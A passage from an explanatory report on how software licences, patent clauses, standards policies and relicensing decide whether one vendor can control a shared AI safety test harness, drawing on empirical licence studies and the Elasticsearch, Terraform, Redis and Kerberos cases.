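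But the company in the example never submitted its module. Apache defines a contributor as the licensor or anyone whose submitted work the licensor has incorporated, so a company that only takes the code grants no patent licence in return. Even if the company had contributed other improvements, its grant would cover only the patents needed to use those improvements, so it could fix many bugs in the shared harness without licensing its patent on the scoring method.

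MPL defines a contributor more broadly, as anyone who creates or contributes to the covered files. If the company wrote the scoring method into one of the harness's existing files and distributed that file, its patent grant would take effect even if it never offered the change to the main project. The company can avoid this by putting the method in a separate file. It also grants nothing while it only runs the software on its own servers, because the grant takes effect only when a contributor first distributes its contribution.

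Under the GPL and AGPL, a company that releases the whole program, including the scorer, also licenses the patents needed to use its version. This patent licence covers patents the company acquires later, but not those infringed only because someone else changes the program further. The hosted service creates no patent licence under the GPL, because the company releases nothing. Under the AGPL, customers can demand the source of a modified version, and the patent licence would come with it.

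The GPL and AGPL also limit selective patent deals. If a company distributes the program and gives some recipients a patent licence for their copies, that licence automatically extends to everyone who receives the program or a version based on it. The company therefore cannot promise not to sue some laboratories while threatening to sue others over the same software. However, this rule does not protect a laboratory that writes its own program from scratch.

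Patents held by outsiders remain a problem. The GPL and AGPL forbid distributors from collecting patent royalties from those who receive the program. A distributor that has agreed with a patent holder to collect them must stop distributing the program. This keeps later users from paying royalties on software that is meant to be free, but it also means a patent dispute can interrupt the distribution of a shared test.

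### What happens when the company sues

Apache 2.0 penalises patent suits over the shared code. If the company files a suit or counterclaim against anyone alleging that the harness or a contribution in it infringes a patent, the patent licences it received for the harness end on the day it files. The company keeps its copyright licence, though, so the penalty has little effect if no other contributor has a relevant patent.

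The MPL's penalty is harsher because a company that starts such a suit loses both its copyright and patent licences from every contributor to the software. But the MPL exempts counterclaims, so a company already facing a patent suit can respond with its own patents without losing those licences. This seems fair to a company that did not sue first, although it leaves the code's users exposed to the counterclaim.

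Under GPLv3, a licensee may not bring a patent suit or counterclaim over the program it received. The GNU Project's *What Does “The Program” Mean in GPLv3?* describes this condition as similar in scope to the Apache licence's and limited to the program in question. A company that uses GPL programs A and B and sues over B could lose its rights to B but not to A. The Free Software Foundation's lawyers and programmers considered broader retaliation clauses unlikely to benefit the community.

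These penalties would rarely stop the company in the example. If it sued a laboratory for putting the scoring method in an independently written tool, its infringement claim would not be against the shared harness, so it would lose nothing under any of the six licences. The result could differ if someone had added the method to the main harness and the company sued over that code. Even then, the GNU Project reads "the Program" as the particular copy that a licensee received, so a company that still uses an older GPL copy may be free to sue over a feature added later.

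### The dispute over implied patent licences

The MIT and BSD texts do not mention patents. This matters for AI because EleutherAI's harness and Inspect both use the MIT licence. FOSSA's *Open Source Licenses 101* reports that experts believe the language of permissive licences other than Apache also grants patent rights. MIT, for example, gives permission to "use" and "sell" the software, and Apache's express patent grant contains the same verbs. It would be strange if a company could give people permission to use its software and then sue them for infringing its patents by using it.

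An implied licence is still less certain than an express one, because a court has to infer it and courts in different countries may reach different answers. It may also be unclear whether the licence covers every contributor's patents, or versions that somebody else has changed. BSD supports an implied patent licence slightly less than MIT does, since it permits "redistribution and use" without mentioning sale. The Apache licence's text settles most of these points.

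The MIT licence's disclaimer of any warranty of "noninfringement" is a weak argument against an implied patent licence. The disclaimer means that the authors do not promise users that the software is free of other people's patents, which is different from reserving a right to sue users over the authors' own patents.

Among the newer licences, MPL states that distributing the software implies no additional rights, whereas the GPL and AGPL preserve any implied licence that patent law already provides. The GNU Project notes that such a licence can bind companies that redistribute a program without contributing to it. This could help laboratories that received the harness from the company, but it would not help much in the hosted case, because the company has given nobody any software from which a court could infer permission.

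A dominant vendor may benefit from uncertainty about whether the MIT licence covers patents, even if the vendor would eventually lose in court. A small laboratory that receives a threatening letter has to pay a lawyer to find out whether MIT protects it, while the Apache licence has a specific patent clause for the lawyer to apply. Apache is therefore the better permissive licence where contributors may hold patents.

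### The project's name

None of the six licences gives the company a general right to market its service under the harness's name. MIT contains no terms on names. BSD forbids using contributors' names to endorse or promote a derived product without written permission. Apache grants no trademark rights except for reasonable and customary use in describing the software's origin, and MPL grants none beyond what its notice rules require. The GPL and AGPL let authors add terms that refuse trademark rights or forbid misrepresenting the code's origin.

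Whether the company can keep the name therefore depends mainly on who owns it. The Apache Software Foundation's *License FAQ* lists its project names and logos as trademarks, so the foundation can object if a vendor misuses one. A loose group of researchers that never protected its project's name may find it harder to object. The company could also avoid the name and truthfully say that it based its service on the harness. Customers might then compare its scores with published ones without realising that the scoring method has changed.

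If the company owned the name itself, it could put the secret scorer into the official version and use trademark law to make anyone who forked the old open version call it something else. The fork might measure safety exactly as users had originally agreed, but only the company's altered version would carry the name that customers recognise.

### Rights in the specification

The patent grants in Apache, MPL and the GPL apply only to particular code. A laboratory that writes a new harness from the published specification, using none of the company's code, therefore gets no patent licence from them.

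The text of a standard may also need a separate licence from the code. The MIT licence covers a program's "associated documentation files", which might include a specification in the same repository. But if the authors publish the specification elsewhere, whether others may copy or revise it depends on its own terms. Permission to change the harness does not by itself allow anyone to issue a revised standard based on that text.

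Standards bodies ask participants to license their patents to everyone who implements the standard. *Coffee & Standards* (Rudin, 2026), a guide by a Microsoft lawyer, treats "necessary claims" as central to such policies. These are patent claims that an implementation cannot avoid infringing. Because the licence covers implementations of the specification, it protects a laboratory that writes its own code as well as one that copies the reference implementation.

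Some policies let the patent holder charge fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) fees, while others require it to license the patents free of charge. *Taking technological infrastructure seriously* (Mair, 2017) reports that formal standards bodies usually choose FRAND, while web and internet bodies tend to favour royalty-free terms. Under W3C's policy, those who help develop a standard agree not to charge anyone for using it. A group of major standards organisations from around the world passed a resolution strongly opposing compulsory free licensing.

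FRAND licensing is hard to combine with open source even when the fee is small. Gamalielsson and colleagues explain that legal experts have found common FRAND licences incompatible with open-source licensing because recipients of the patent licence cannot pass it on. Open-source developers need to pass on that permission because they cannot know everyone who will copy their code. For some ISO standards, research has found that it may be impossible to establish the terms and obtain all the necessary patent licences.

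The reference software for the video compression standards H.264 and H.265 comes under a BSD-based licence that expressly excludes patent rights. A programmer can read the code, change it and use it to check another implementation. But a company that builds a video product from it may still need permission from the owners of patents on the compression methods. The exclusion also removes most of the argument for an implied patent licence, which a company could try to make under an ordinary BSD licence.

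A safety test released on such terms would let anyone read the code, inspect the scoring method and look for bias. But a laboratory could still face a patent claim for running the test or building a competing version, so the patent holders could influence who may test products.

The Community Specification License is a ready-made alternative for groups that develop specifications in public repositories. Contributors license their text and grant royalty-free use of the patents needed to implement the specification, so a small group gets these promises without setting up a full standards body. Rudin classes the licence as a hybrid of open source and traditional standards work.

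These promises may not cover patents that the specification does not make necessary. If the company in the example joined the group and the specification required its scoring method, a royalty-free policy would normally oblige the company to license the patent. If the specification let each laboratory choose how to score answers, the promise might not cover the company's method, because laboratories could comply without using it. A group that wants protection from this patent has to specify the scoring method precisely or obtain a separate promise.

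The company could also refuse to join. Mair argues that royalty-free standards can be as innovative as those with royalties, but are more exposed to lawsuits from companies that the policy drives away, especially those that earn money only from patents. A stricter policy may bring in fewer patents, so a committee has to consider who is likely to stay outside as well as how generous its members' promises look.

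Courts have rarely tested the wording of these promises, so a laboratory relying on an unusual clause may have no earlier decision to guide it. Rudin expects that most patent commitments in standards will never be litigated, and thinks a well-known form that people trust can achieve more than a technically better one that nobody recognises.

### Contributor agreements and relicensing

The company in this example would have far more freedom if it owned the copyright in the harness, because owners do not need a licence to use their own code. It could release the harness to the public under the AGPL and also sell copies under a proprietary licence.

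Outside contributions complicate relicensing, since programmers or their employers normally keep the copyright in the code they submit. Under Apache 2.0, contributions are licensed on the same terms as the rest of the project unless the contributor says otherwise. The licence also leaves in force any separate agreement between the contributor and the project, so a contributor agreement can allow relicensing.

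Such an agreement matters most in a copyleft project. Suppose 200 people have contributed to an AGPL harness without signing one. To release a closed version, the company would need permission from everyone whose code remained in it, or would have to replace that code. If all 200 had signed agreements allowing relicensing, the company could release the closed version without asking them. Copyright spread among many owners is rather like the scattered strips of land in Vetter's account, in that no single owner can redirect the whole to its own benefit.

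Under a permissive licence, the company can put proprietary terms on its later changes without a contributor agreement, as long as it keeps the required notices, so having an agreement gives it less extra power. However, its closed version becomes the successor to the shared tool because the company controls the official repository. Anyone else could sell a closed version, but users would have less reason to adopt it.

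Combining the AGPL with a broad contributor agreement can give the owner an advantage over everyone else. Competitors that offer a modified harness online must share their source code with users, but the owner can add outside improvements from the open edition to a closed edition with its secret scorer. This is one way to run an open-core business. Users who see only the AGPL may not realise that its strictest conditions do not apply to the owner.

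Contributor agreements have legitimate uses too. A neutral foundation may need broad rights to correct an early licensing mistake or move to a newer licence, and it has no competing product to favour. The danger depends on who receives the rights and whether they may use them to release future versions under a closed licence. A project can reduce the danger by allowing relicensing only under open-source licences, or by leaving the rights with individual contributors.

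Existing copies stay open after relicensing because the licences give the owner no right to withdraw permission at will. Apache's copyright licence is "perpetual" and "irrevocable", and the AGPL's permissions cannot be revoked as long as users meet the conditions. MIT, BSD and MPL do not use the word "irrevocable", but none of them gives the owner a right to withdraw permission because its business plan has changed. When HashiCorp relicensed its infrastructure tool Terraform in 2023, earlier versions remained available under MPL.

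In the example, other laboratories could fork the last open version of the harness, but they would need the company's permission to copy its later closed improvements.

### Choosing between control and adoption

Copyleft protects much better than a permissive licence when the main threat is a closed version that customers install, as Vetter argued. But a company that never adopts the harness has no duty to share anything. Its lawyers may fear that a copyleft licence will force it to disclose other code, even if it plans only to test its own models internally. This fear is often exaggerated, because neither the GPL nor the AGPL requires a company to publish a private harness, and testing a model does not usually make the model part of the testing program. Still, a company may prefer a permissive tool to paying for legal advice on every change.

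Government buyers have had similar doubts. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, in *Untangling AI Openness*, recall that US agencies briefly considered excluding GPL software from sensitive systems. The Department of Defense commissioned a report on whether to ban open-source software. The report, published in 2003, advised against a ban, and the proposed exclusion did not go ahead.

Copyleft does not prevent wide use. Gamalielsson and colleagues cite earlier research in which 60% of 200 software projects used a licence from the GPL family. That figure cannot show how many companies would have joined those projects under MIT or Apache, or how AI vendors would react to a copyleft safety test. A company with a closed model and a large legal department may weigh the risks differently from an ordinary software project.

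MPL is a compromise for a harness that companies want to connect to private systems. Companies that distribute changed versions of the shared files must disclose the changes, but they can keep confidential code in separate files. In safety tests, this exception may protect the part that outsiders need to inspect, as it does with the secret scorer. A project that chooses MPL should put the scoring rules in the shared files from the start, so that companies cannot distribute altered versions of those rules without showing the changes.

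The AGPL is a stronger choice if the developers expect vendors to offer modified harnesses online, but it is also the licence that hosting companies have most reason to avoid. If the leading vendors refuse to use an AGPL tool and agree on a permissively licensed rival, the rival may become the standard even though the AGPL still protects the original project's code. Choosing MIT gives up useful protection if the vendors would have adopted the tool under the AGPL anyway. The right choice depends on how much the vendors need that particular tool, which the developers may not know when they first publish the code.

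## Statistical studies of licences and standards, and forks after licence changes

Researchers have studied which licences open-source projects choose, who maintains the projects, and who keeps contributing after an owner changes the licence. None of these studies measures capture directly, but several measure things associated with it, such as one company's share of the work.

### Licences and maintainers of 24 standards

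The study closest to the subject is by Gamalielsson and colleagues, who recorded the licence and maintainer of one open implementation for each of 24 standards. Nine implementations had permissive licences and fifteen had copyleft licences, of which eight were strict, such as the GPL, and seven were weak, such as the MPL.

Foundations maintained nine of the 24, communities of contributors maintained five, and other non-profits maintained four. Only two belonged to larger US companies. MulticoreWare maintained x265, which compresses video in the H.265 format, and Alfresco Software maintained a document management system. Both programs were copyleft, and x265 was also available on proprietary terms. Offering both licences makes commercial sense because customers that cannot accept the GPL's conditions have a reason to pay for an exemption. A copyleft licence therefore does not rule out a company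 being in charge of a project.

The researchers found a claim to be a reference implementation for only five of the 24: Open Source MANO (which manages telecoms networks), the encryption library OpenSSL, the Apache web server, the domain name server BIND 9, and libpng (which handles PNG images). BIND 9 had the MPL and the other four had permissive licences. None belonged to a company. Their maintainers were non-profits, a community and a standards body, which is reassuring because the maintainers of a reference implementation have power over the standard. But five cases are too few to show that neutral maintainers can safely do without copyleft.

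The researchers used a purposive sample, picking cases to suit their question and favouring widely used programs. The fifteen-to-nine split therefore describes these 24 programs and is weak evidence about standards in general.

The study also measured availability rather than control. It recorded when each project last released a version or changed its code, and 21 of the 24 had done so within a year. It did not record who could accept changes, which companies paid the programmers, or whether a maintainer had ever rejected a rival's work. For example, the entry for the Linux kernel names the Linux Foundation as maintainer but omits the many companies whose employees write the code.

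### Why projects choose particular licences

*The Scope of Open Source Licensing* (Lerner and Tirole, 2005) helps to explain these choices with a much larger sample. It examined 38,610 projects listed in May 2002 on SourceForge, then the main website for hosting open-source software. Full information, including the licence, was available for about 40% of them. The GPL accounted for 72% of the licences, its weaker relative the LGPL for 10% and BSD for 7%.

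Lerner and Tirole start from a simple model of what a project's founder can expect. Outside programmers join a project if

*a + b + c + wπ(c) ≥ U*

Here *a* is the project's general appeal, and *b* is this community's particular enthusiasm for it, which the founder cannot know in advance. The term *c* is protection against "hijacking", in which a company adds closed code to the shared program and its version comes to dominate the market. This protection rises as the licence gets stricter. *π(c)* is the money programmers can make from related products, which falls as the licence gets stricter, and *w* is the weight they give to that money. *U* is the value of whatever else they could be working on.

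If programmers care more about protection than about the lost income, a dull project must offer a strict licence to attract them, while an exciting one can attract them with a permissive licence. The model also implies that a founder whom programmers distrust, such as a company, must offer more protection.

The data mostly fit Lerner and Tirole's predictions. Of the projects whose licences were all of the GPL type, 62.3% were for ordinary users and 57.3% were for other developers. Among the remaining projects, the figures were 42.0% and 78.5%. They had expected this difference because programmers can impress their peers by working on developers' tools, and so need less persuading to contribute. Software from corporate settings was more likely to have a restrictive licence. AI test harnesses are developers' tools, so the MIT licences on EleutherAI's harness and Inspect are what one would expect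 from these findings.

Lerner and Tirole also argue that programmers who want their software to become a standard should prefer a permissive licence, despite the risk of hijacking, because other companies need to combine the software with their own products. They expected to see this preference in internet projects, where standards were especially important at the time, but found little sign of it. Internet projects made up 24.1% of projects with GPL-type licences and 23.9% of the others. They were slightly less likely to have a GPL-type licence only after the researchers adjusted for other characteristics. Most internet software is not a standard, so the argument rests more on theory than on these figures.

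If the argument is right, the projects most likely to become standards are also the ones that give up copyleft's protection against closed versions.

### What licence choice does to claims about cause

Fershtman and Gandal (2007), in *Open source software*, studied 71 SourceForge projects and found that output per contributor was much higher under less restrictive licences. They suggest that people who join projects with restrictive licences often want the recognition of being publicly listed as contributors, and have little reason to do more once they are listed.

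Permissive projects do not necessarily produce more in total. In an earlier working paper, *The Determinants of Output Per Contributor in Open Source Projects*, the same economists attributed much of the difference in output per contributor to the larger number of contributors on projects with restrictive licences. If 40 people each write 500 lines and 10 people each write 2,000, output per person differs by a factor of four, but both projects have 20,000 lines. The project with 40 contributors might be better placed to resist capture, since more people know the code well enough to continue it elsewhere.

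*Impacts of License Choice and Organizational Sponsorship on User Interest* used subscriber counts for 138 projects and found that users were most attracted to permissively licensed software with a sponsor from outside the market. The licence's effect on development activity depended on the type of sponsor. An average effect for the MIT licence or the GPL may therefore combine opposite effects in company and non-profit projects.

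Nobody assigns licences at random, which weakens all these comparisons. In *The Determinants of Open Source Quality*, Popovici (2007) at first found a strong correlation between highly restrictive licences and the rate at which projects fixed bugs. Popovici then cautioned that licence choice is probably endogenous, meaning that it depends on features of the project that may also affect that rate.

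An invented example shows how badly this can mislead. Suppose companies run 100 projects and communities run another 100, and that 80% of the company projects and 20% of the community projects have one dominant vendor, whatever the licence. If companies choose copyleft for 75 of their projects and communities choose it for 25 of theirs, the results are as follows.

| Licence | Company projects | Community projects | Projects that one vendor dominates |
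|---|---|---|---|
| Copyleft | 75 | 25 | 65 of 100 |
| Permissive | 25 | 75 | 35 of 100 |

Copyleft has no effect in this example, but a researcher who looked only at licences would conclude that it nearly doubles the risk of domination. In other cases, the bias could just as easily make copyleft look protective. Adjusting for the type of owner would solve the problem here, but real projects also differ in things that are hard to measure, such as how much programmers trust the founder.

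### Commercial interests and delay in committees

*Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2012) offers a better comparison for standards committees. It examines whether commercial interests slowed down the IETF. Between 1993 and 2001, the share of IETF participants from private companies rose from about 50% to over 80%. The detailed figures here come from the article's 2010 manuscript, which uses 2,601 drafts submitted to IETF working groups between 1993 and 2003.

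Standards might have taken longer for innocent reasons, such as harder technical problems. To allow for this, Simcoe used a second kind of IETF document, which offers information or describes an experiment but carries no official endorsement. The same committees review both kinds in the same way, so both should suffer equally from a slow chair or a difficult subject. Only the endorsed standards give companies much to fight over. In simplified form, the equation is

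*T = αS + βD + τ(S × D) + other factors*

*T* is the number of days from the first draft to the last. *S* is 1 for a standard and 0 for an unendorsed document, and *D* is the percentage of email domains on the committee's mailing list that are commercial. *β* measures any link between commercial participation and ordinary delay, and *τ* measures the extra delay for standards.

Simcoe's main estimate of *τ* was 7.8 days for each percentage point. At that rate, a rise of 30 points, roughly what the IETF experienced, would add 234 days, or about eight months. When Simcoe compared only documents from the same committee, the estimate fell to 5.4 days, or more than five months for a 30-point rise. Drafts with academic or non-profit authors also took longer as standards, by three to six months in most of the estimates. Simcoe suggests that these authors have less to offer in a compromise, since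 they cannot trade concessions across several committees or markets as a large company can.

The simpler estimate could be flawed because a committee might turn a controversial standard into an unendorsed document to get it published. Simcoe checked for this by counting words such as "MUST" and "SHALL" in the first draft, which indicate that the authors intended a standard. This method gave a larger effect of 12.3 days per point, so the simpler estimate probably does not overstate the effect.

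The delays are evidence that companies fought over what the standards should contain, but not that any one company won. In Simcoe's model, a committee takes too long when members gain privately from having their own proposal chosen and cannot cheaply compensate the losers. The power to delay is spread among the members, which protects them from one another but can also benefit a vendor that profits from the status quo. The study does not compare software licences, and the mechanism it describes does not depend on them.

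### Licence changes as natural experiments

When a company changes the licence of an established project, the code and users are initially the same, so comparing the project before and after the change avoids some of the problems of comparing different projects. Foster (2024), in *The New Dynamics of Open Source*, made such comparisons for three widely used programs whose owners abandoned open licences. Dawn Foster is director of data science at CHAOSS, a project that develops measures of the health of open-source communities.

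The three programs are commercial products that many other companies relied on, so they are closer to de facto standards than to formal ones. Foster counted commits (recorded changes to a project's code) and matched contributors to employers using email addresses, online profiles and manual searches. To keep the work manageable, the comparison covers only people with at least ten commits in a period for Elasticsearch and its fork, and at least five for the others.

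A licence change is still not a true experiment, because the owner chooses when to make it. Foster quotes Riehle's view that vendors typically leave open source once their product has matured and they need the goodwill less. Foster also chose the three cases because each ended in a fork.

### Elasticsearch and OpenSearch

Elasticsearch is a search engine that companies build into their own systems. Its owner, Elastic, published it under Apache 2.0 until 3 February 2021, then offered new versions under a choice of two licences, the Server Side Public License (SSPL) and its own Elastic License. The Open Source Initiative accepts neither as open source. Elastic complained that Amazon was profiting from the program without collaborating as expected in open-source projects.

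Amazon sold Elasticsearch as a service to its cloud customers and wanted to continue. On 12 April 2021 it forked version 7.10.2, which was still under Apache 2.0, and called the result OpenSearch. Amazon owned the fork, and Amazon employees did most of the work on it.

The licence change made almost no difference to who developed Elasticsearch. In the year before it, Elastic's regular contributors made 92% of the commits and wrote 96% of the added lines. Three outsiders passed the threshold of ten commits, together making 1% of the total. A year later the company's shares were 91% and 96%. Elastic had therefore controlled development just as fully under Apache 2.0, one of the most permissive open licences, although that licence let outsiders take the code and develop it separately.

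Foster describes the fork as becoming more diverse, because the share of added lines from Amazon's regular contributors fell from 80% in the first year to 63% in the year to September 2024. But in the same study, their share of commits rose from 34% to 49%, while that of regular outside contributors fell from 15% to 13%. Some of the rise may come from counting only people with at least ten commits as regular contributors, since seven Amazon employees met that threshold in the first year and 40 did in the later one. The diversity was also fragile, because one person at the company Aiven wrote about three-quarters of the lines that regular outsiders added in the later year.

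Elastic added the AGPL as a further licence option on 29 August 2024, which made Elasticsearch open source again. Amazon transferred OpenSearch to the Linux Foundation on 16 September 2024.

### Terraform and OpenTofu

Terraform automatically sets up servers and networks that engineers describe in text files. HashiCorp published it under MPL 2.0, a weak copyleft licence, until 10 August 2023, when the company moved Terraform and its other open-source products to the Business Source License, which restricts commercial use by competitors.

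Copyleft did not prevent the licence change, because the MPL does not bind an owner that holds sufficient rights in outside contributions. Outsiders had also written very little of Terraform. In the year before the change, only two people from outside HashiCorp made five or more commits. Together they made 13, compared with 971 by the company's regular contributors.

Users drove the fork. They first published a manifesto asking HashiCorp to return to an open licence, and more than 100 companies and 1,000 individuals supported the manifesto by the time of the fork. They announced the fork on 25 August, about two weeks after the licence change, and launched it in September as OpenTofu, a Linux Foundation project under MPL 2.0.

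In OpenTofu's first year, 31 people at 11 organisations each made at least five commits to it, and none of them had contributed to Terraform before. Far fewer companies did the work than had signed the manifesto. Spacelift employees wrote 55% of the added lines, and Env0 and Scalr employees wrote another 24%. These companies funded the fork mainly by paying people to write its code.

HashiCorp's own development carried on much as before, with two regular outside contributors in the following year, the same number as earlier. In 2024 IBM was buying the company. The timeline in *Power Dynamics, Rug Pulls, and Other Corporate Impacts on OSS Sustainability*, a March 2026 talk (Foster, 2026), shows Elasticsearch and Redis returning to an open licence but records no such step for Terraform.

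### Redis and Valkey

Redis keeps data in a computer's memory so that other programs can reach it quickly. The company of the same name published it under the BSD 3-Clause licence and said in 2018 that it would always stay under that licence. On 20 March 2024 the company moved new versions to a choice of the SSPL or its own Redis Source Available License. It gave a reason similar to Elastic's, saying that cloud providers were profiting from the program and making it hard to sustain its business.

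In the year before Redis changed its licence, 12 people from other companies made five or more commits each, and their 319 commits were 54% of the total. Six Redis employees made 164, or 28%. Redis employees added far more lines, although Foster explains that a few very large changes inflated that count.

This wide participation did not stop the company from relicensing, since BSD let it keep using outsiders' earlier contributions. Participation did affect what happened next, because existing contributors launched Valkey from Redis 7.2.4 eight days later, as a Linux Foundation project under BSD, with public support from their employers.

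In the six months after the licence change, no outsider made at least five commits to Redis. In the same period, 29 people at ten organisations made at least five commits to Valkey, including 18 who had contributed to Redis. Over Valkey's first full year, according to Foster's talk, the numbers reached 52 people at 13 companies, including 22 former Redis contributors. Redis added the AGPL on 1 May 2025, a little over a year after it stopped being open source.

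| | Elasticsearch | Terraform | Redis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original licence | Apache 2.0 | MPL 2.0 | BSD 3-Clause |
| Regular outsiders' share of commits in the year before the change | 1% | 1% | 54% |
| Date of the change | February 2021 | August 2023 | March 2024 |
| Fork and first home | OpenSearch, Amazon | OpenTofu, Linux Foundation | Valkey, Linux Foundation |
| Main source of work on the fork | Amazon | Spacelift, Env0 and Scalr | Amazon, Tencent, Huawei and others |
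| Return to an open licence | AGPL option, August 2024 | None recorded by March 2026 | AGPL option, May 2025 |

### Users after the split

Users, unlike contributors, mostly leave no public record, so Foster uses GitHub stars and social forks as a rough measure of use. On GitHub, a website where developers share code, a star is a bookmark and a social fork is a personal copy, often made to propose a change. By this measure, people still use both the original and the fork in all three cases, but the originals have lost some users to the forks. The shift is larger for Terraform and Redis, whose forks began in a foundation.

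GitHub stars are a weak measure of use, because people can bookmark software they never install and large companies can run it without leaving any trace on GitHub. The figures suggest only that many users moved and many stayed. No fork replaced the vendor's original product, but all three vendors lost some users.

It is harder to tell whether the forks caused Elastic and Redis to return to open licences. Both returned after the forks appeared, but HashiCorp also faced a well-supported fork and did not return to an open licence. Elastic and Redis may instead have returned because relicensing benefited them less than they had hoped. Foster cites an analysis by the research firm RedMonk that found no evidence that relicensing affected vendors' financial results.

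The return was also only partial, because both companies kept their other licences alongside the AGPL. The AGPL also gives them an advantage over the forks. Lerner and Tirole had already pointed out that a GPL project can take in BSD code, but a BSD project that takes in GPL code effectively becomes a GPL project. The AGPL works the same way, so Redis can use Valkey's improvements, but Valkey cannot use Redis's new AGPL code without giving up its BSD terms.

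### What made a fork viable

These three cases can give too hopeful an impression. Foster counted about 18 projects that vendors had moved from open-source to other licences since 2018, and only five sustained forks followed. Besides the three described here, there were OpenSearch Dashboards, a fork of Elastic's Kibana, and OpenBao, a fork of HashiCorp's Vault. These two resulted from the same licensing decisions as OpenSearch and OpenTofu, so all five forks trace back to decisions by three companies. MongoDB began the recent wave by relicensing its database in 2018, and no fork resulted.

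All the successful forks had backing from companies that could pay programmers and had a strong reason to do so. Amazon was already selling services based on Elasticsearch, and Redis named cloud providers' profits as the reason for its licence change. In the fork-threat model's terms, a few organisations stood to lose so much that they would cover the maintenance whether or not anyone else contributed. Other users could then move to the fork without paying for its upkeep.

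Knowing the original code helped a fork but was not essential. Foster observes that past successful forks were often led by people from the original project, as Valkey was. OpenSearch had only nine people who had contributed to Elasticsearch in the previous year, including a former Elastic employee who had joined Amazon before the split. OpenTofu survived with nobody who had such experience.

Changing the licence helped the vendors' opponents to organise. A licence change happens on a known date and affects all users at once, which largely removes the problem of everyone waiting for someone else to move first. It also gives companies' lawyers a reason to insist on a decision. If a vendor instead slowly adjusted the scoring rules of a safety test, each change could look like ordinary maintenance, and users might never agree on when leaving had become worthwhile.

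A shared AI safety test might also lack a company with Amazon's commercial reason to fork it. Cloud providers earned money by selling the programs they forked, whereas a safety test is usually an expense a laboratory takes on to release something else. A fork would then depend more on a government institute, a foundation or a customer that relies on the results. The three forks also only had to run users' existing systems properly, without persuading a regulator to recognise a new certificate.

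The Linux Foundation's effect is difficult to separate from other factors. OpenTofu and Valkey attracted a wider range of employers than OpenSearch did while Amazon owned it, which suggests that competitors are more willing to work on a project none of them owns. But several companies already wanted those two forks before the foundation took them on. A foundation can host an existing coalition, but it did not have to create one in any of the three cases.

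### Whether control became more dispersed

The commit counts allow a rough comparison of how concentrated the work was. If *s* is each organisation's share of the commits, the effective number of organisations is

*N = 1 / Σs²*

Ten organisations with equal shares give a value of 10, and a project where one company does nearly everything gives a value close to 1. Using Foster's counts for regular contributors, the formula gives about 1.0 for Terraform in the year before the licence change, 2.4 for OpenTofu in its first year, and 4.8 for Valkey in its first six months. Work was therefore more dispersed on OpenTofu than on Terraform, but one company still made about 60% of the OpenTofu commits counted.

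Work was spread more evenly in Valkey than in the other forks. Amazon made about a third of the commits by regular contributors, Tencent about a fifth and Huawei slightly less. But these three, together with Ericsson and Google, made about nine-tenths of them. Control moved from one mid-sized vendor and its outside contributors to a group of much larger companies. These companies compete with one another and none can relicense the project alone, which is an improvement for other users. However, users who employ no Valkey developers still depend on these companies.

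OpenSearch is the clearest case of control passing from one company to another. For more than three years Amazon had much the same powers over it as Elastic had over Elasticsearch, except that OpenSearch had an open licence throughout. Moving OpenSearch to the Linux Foundation ended Amazon's legal ownership but could not by itself change who wrote the code.

Commit counts measure labour, which is only one source of power. A company with few commits may hold a seat on the committee that sets a project's direction, and a frequent contributor may have no approval rights. Foster's figures also leave out people below the thresholds, discussions outside the code and work in secondary repositories.

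A company can control what most users can conveniently install without changing the licence, even when a foundation owns the project. Foster gives the example of Linkerd, which manages traffic between parts of a large application and belongs to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation. Its sponsoring company, Buoyant, put the stable, ready-to-install releases behind a paywall and left the rest of the project open. Perforce did something similar with Puppet, a tool for configuring servers. It kept the licence but made development and releases private, and users responded with a fork called OpenVox.

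## Historical cases in which open code did not prevent control by one vendor

When Elastic, HashiCorp and Redis each changed a licence, users who objected could start a fork from the last open version. In the four cases here, the shared code stayed open, so there was no licence change to prompt a fork. Microsoft added a private extension to a public protocol. Sun Microsystems, and later Oracle, restricted the use of a conformance test. Google relied on contracts with phone makers and, for web browsers, on its wide distribution and large engineering team.

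### Kerberos and the optional field

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed Kerberos, a protocol for checking users' identities, in a research project that began in 1983, and released its implementation under a permissive licence. The IETF published version 5 as a standard in 1993, so a company could write its own implementation from the standard instead of copying MIT's code.

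When someone logs on, a server called the Key Distribution Centre confirms who they are and issues an encrypted ticket. Their computer then presents tickets to other machines, such as a file server, which can verify the user's identity without seeing the password. The standard also included an optional field, authorization_data, for information about what the user may do, such as open the payroll files, but it did not define the field's contents.

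Microsoft adopted Kerberos in Windows 2000 and used a field that the standard called optional to hold a Privilege Attribute Certificate (PAC), which lists the groups the user belongs to. The European Commission (2004) found in its competition decision against Microsoft that Windows 2000 computers in a Windows 2000 network would not accept a ticket without a valid PAC, and that servers running standard Kerberos could neither create nor read one. This made the field compulsory for anyone who wanted to manage a network of Windows computers.

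Part of the design had a sound security purpose. Microsoft's *Utilizing the Windows 2000 Authorization Data in Kerberos Tickets for Access Control* (Brezak, 2002) explains that each PAC carries two digital signatures. One uses the key of the server that will receive the ticket, and stops users from inventing group memberships for themselves. The other uses the Key Distribution Centre's key, and stops an untrusted service from forging a ticket to itself. A rival's Key Distribution Centre would have held both keys, so the signatures would not have kept it out. However, the rival's developers lacked the PAC format and permission to use it.

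Microsoft told the Commission that standard Kerberos could still work with Windows, and cited an article by Paul Hill of MIT. Hill described several arrangements, all of them awkward:

- Servers running MIT's software could join a Windows network, but needed some other way to decide what each user was allowed to do.
- Windows computers could join an MIT network, but somebody had to reconfigure every machine and match up the accounts one by one, which Hill said "does not scale well".
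- An organisation could run both kinds of network side by side.

MIT ran its own version of Kerberos alongside Microsoft's and had to keep duplicate accounts synchronised between them. Unix servers with the right software had been able to manage a Windows network under NTLM, the older Microsoft protocol that Kerberos replaced. In this respect, Microsoft's move to an open standard left its competitors worse off.

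### The terms on which Microsoft published the extension

Standards experts had been asking for Microsoft's Kerberos format for two years, according to Computerworld's *Microsoft Finally Publishes Secret Kerberos Format* (2000). Microsoft said it could not publish the format until Windows 2000 shipped, which happened on 17 February 2000. About ten weeks later, it released a description for review and analysis only.

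Microsoft's specification of the Kerberos PAC format came inside a program that displayed a licence before it would open. *Microsoft document kerberos PAC format* (Allison, 2000) quoted the licence, which described the specification as "confidential information and a trade secret" and forbade readers to disclose it. Jeremy Allison declined the terms. He worked on Samba, an open-source program that lets Unix and Linux servers provide files and printers to Windows computers. The European Commission quoted another clause, under which Microsoft "does not grant you any right to implement this Specification". For an open-source developer, reading the document could be worse than ignoring it, because publishing code based on it might disclose the secret.

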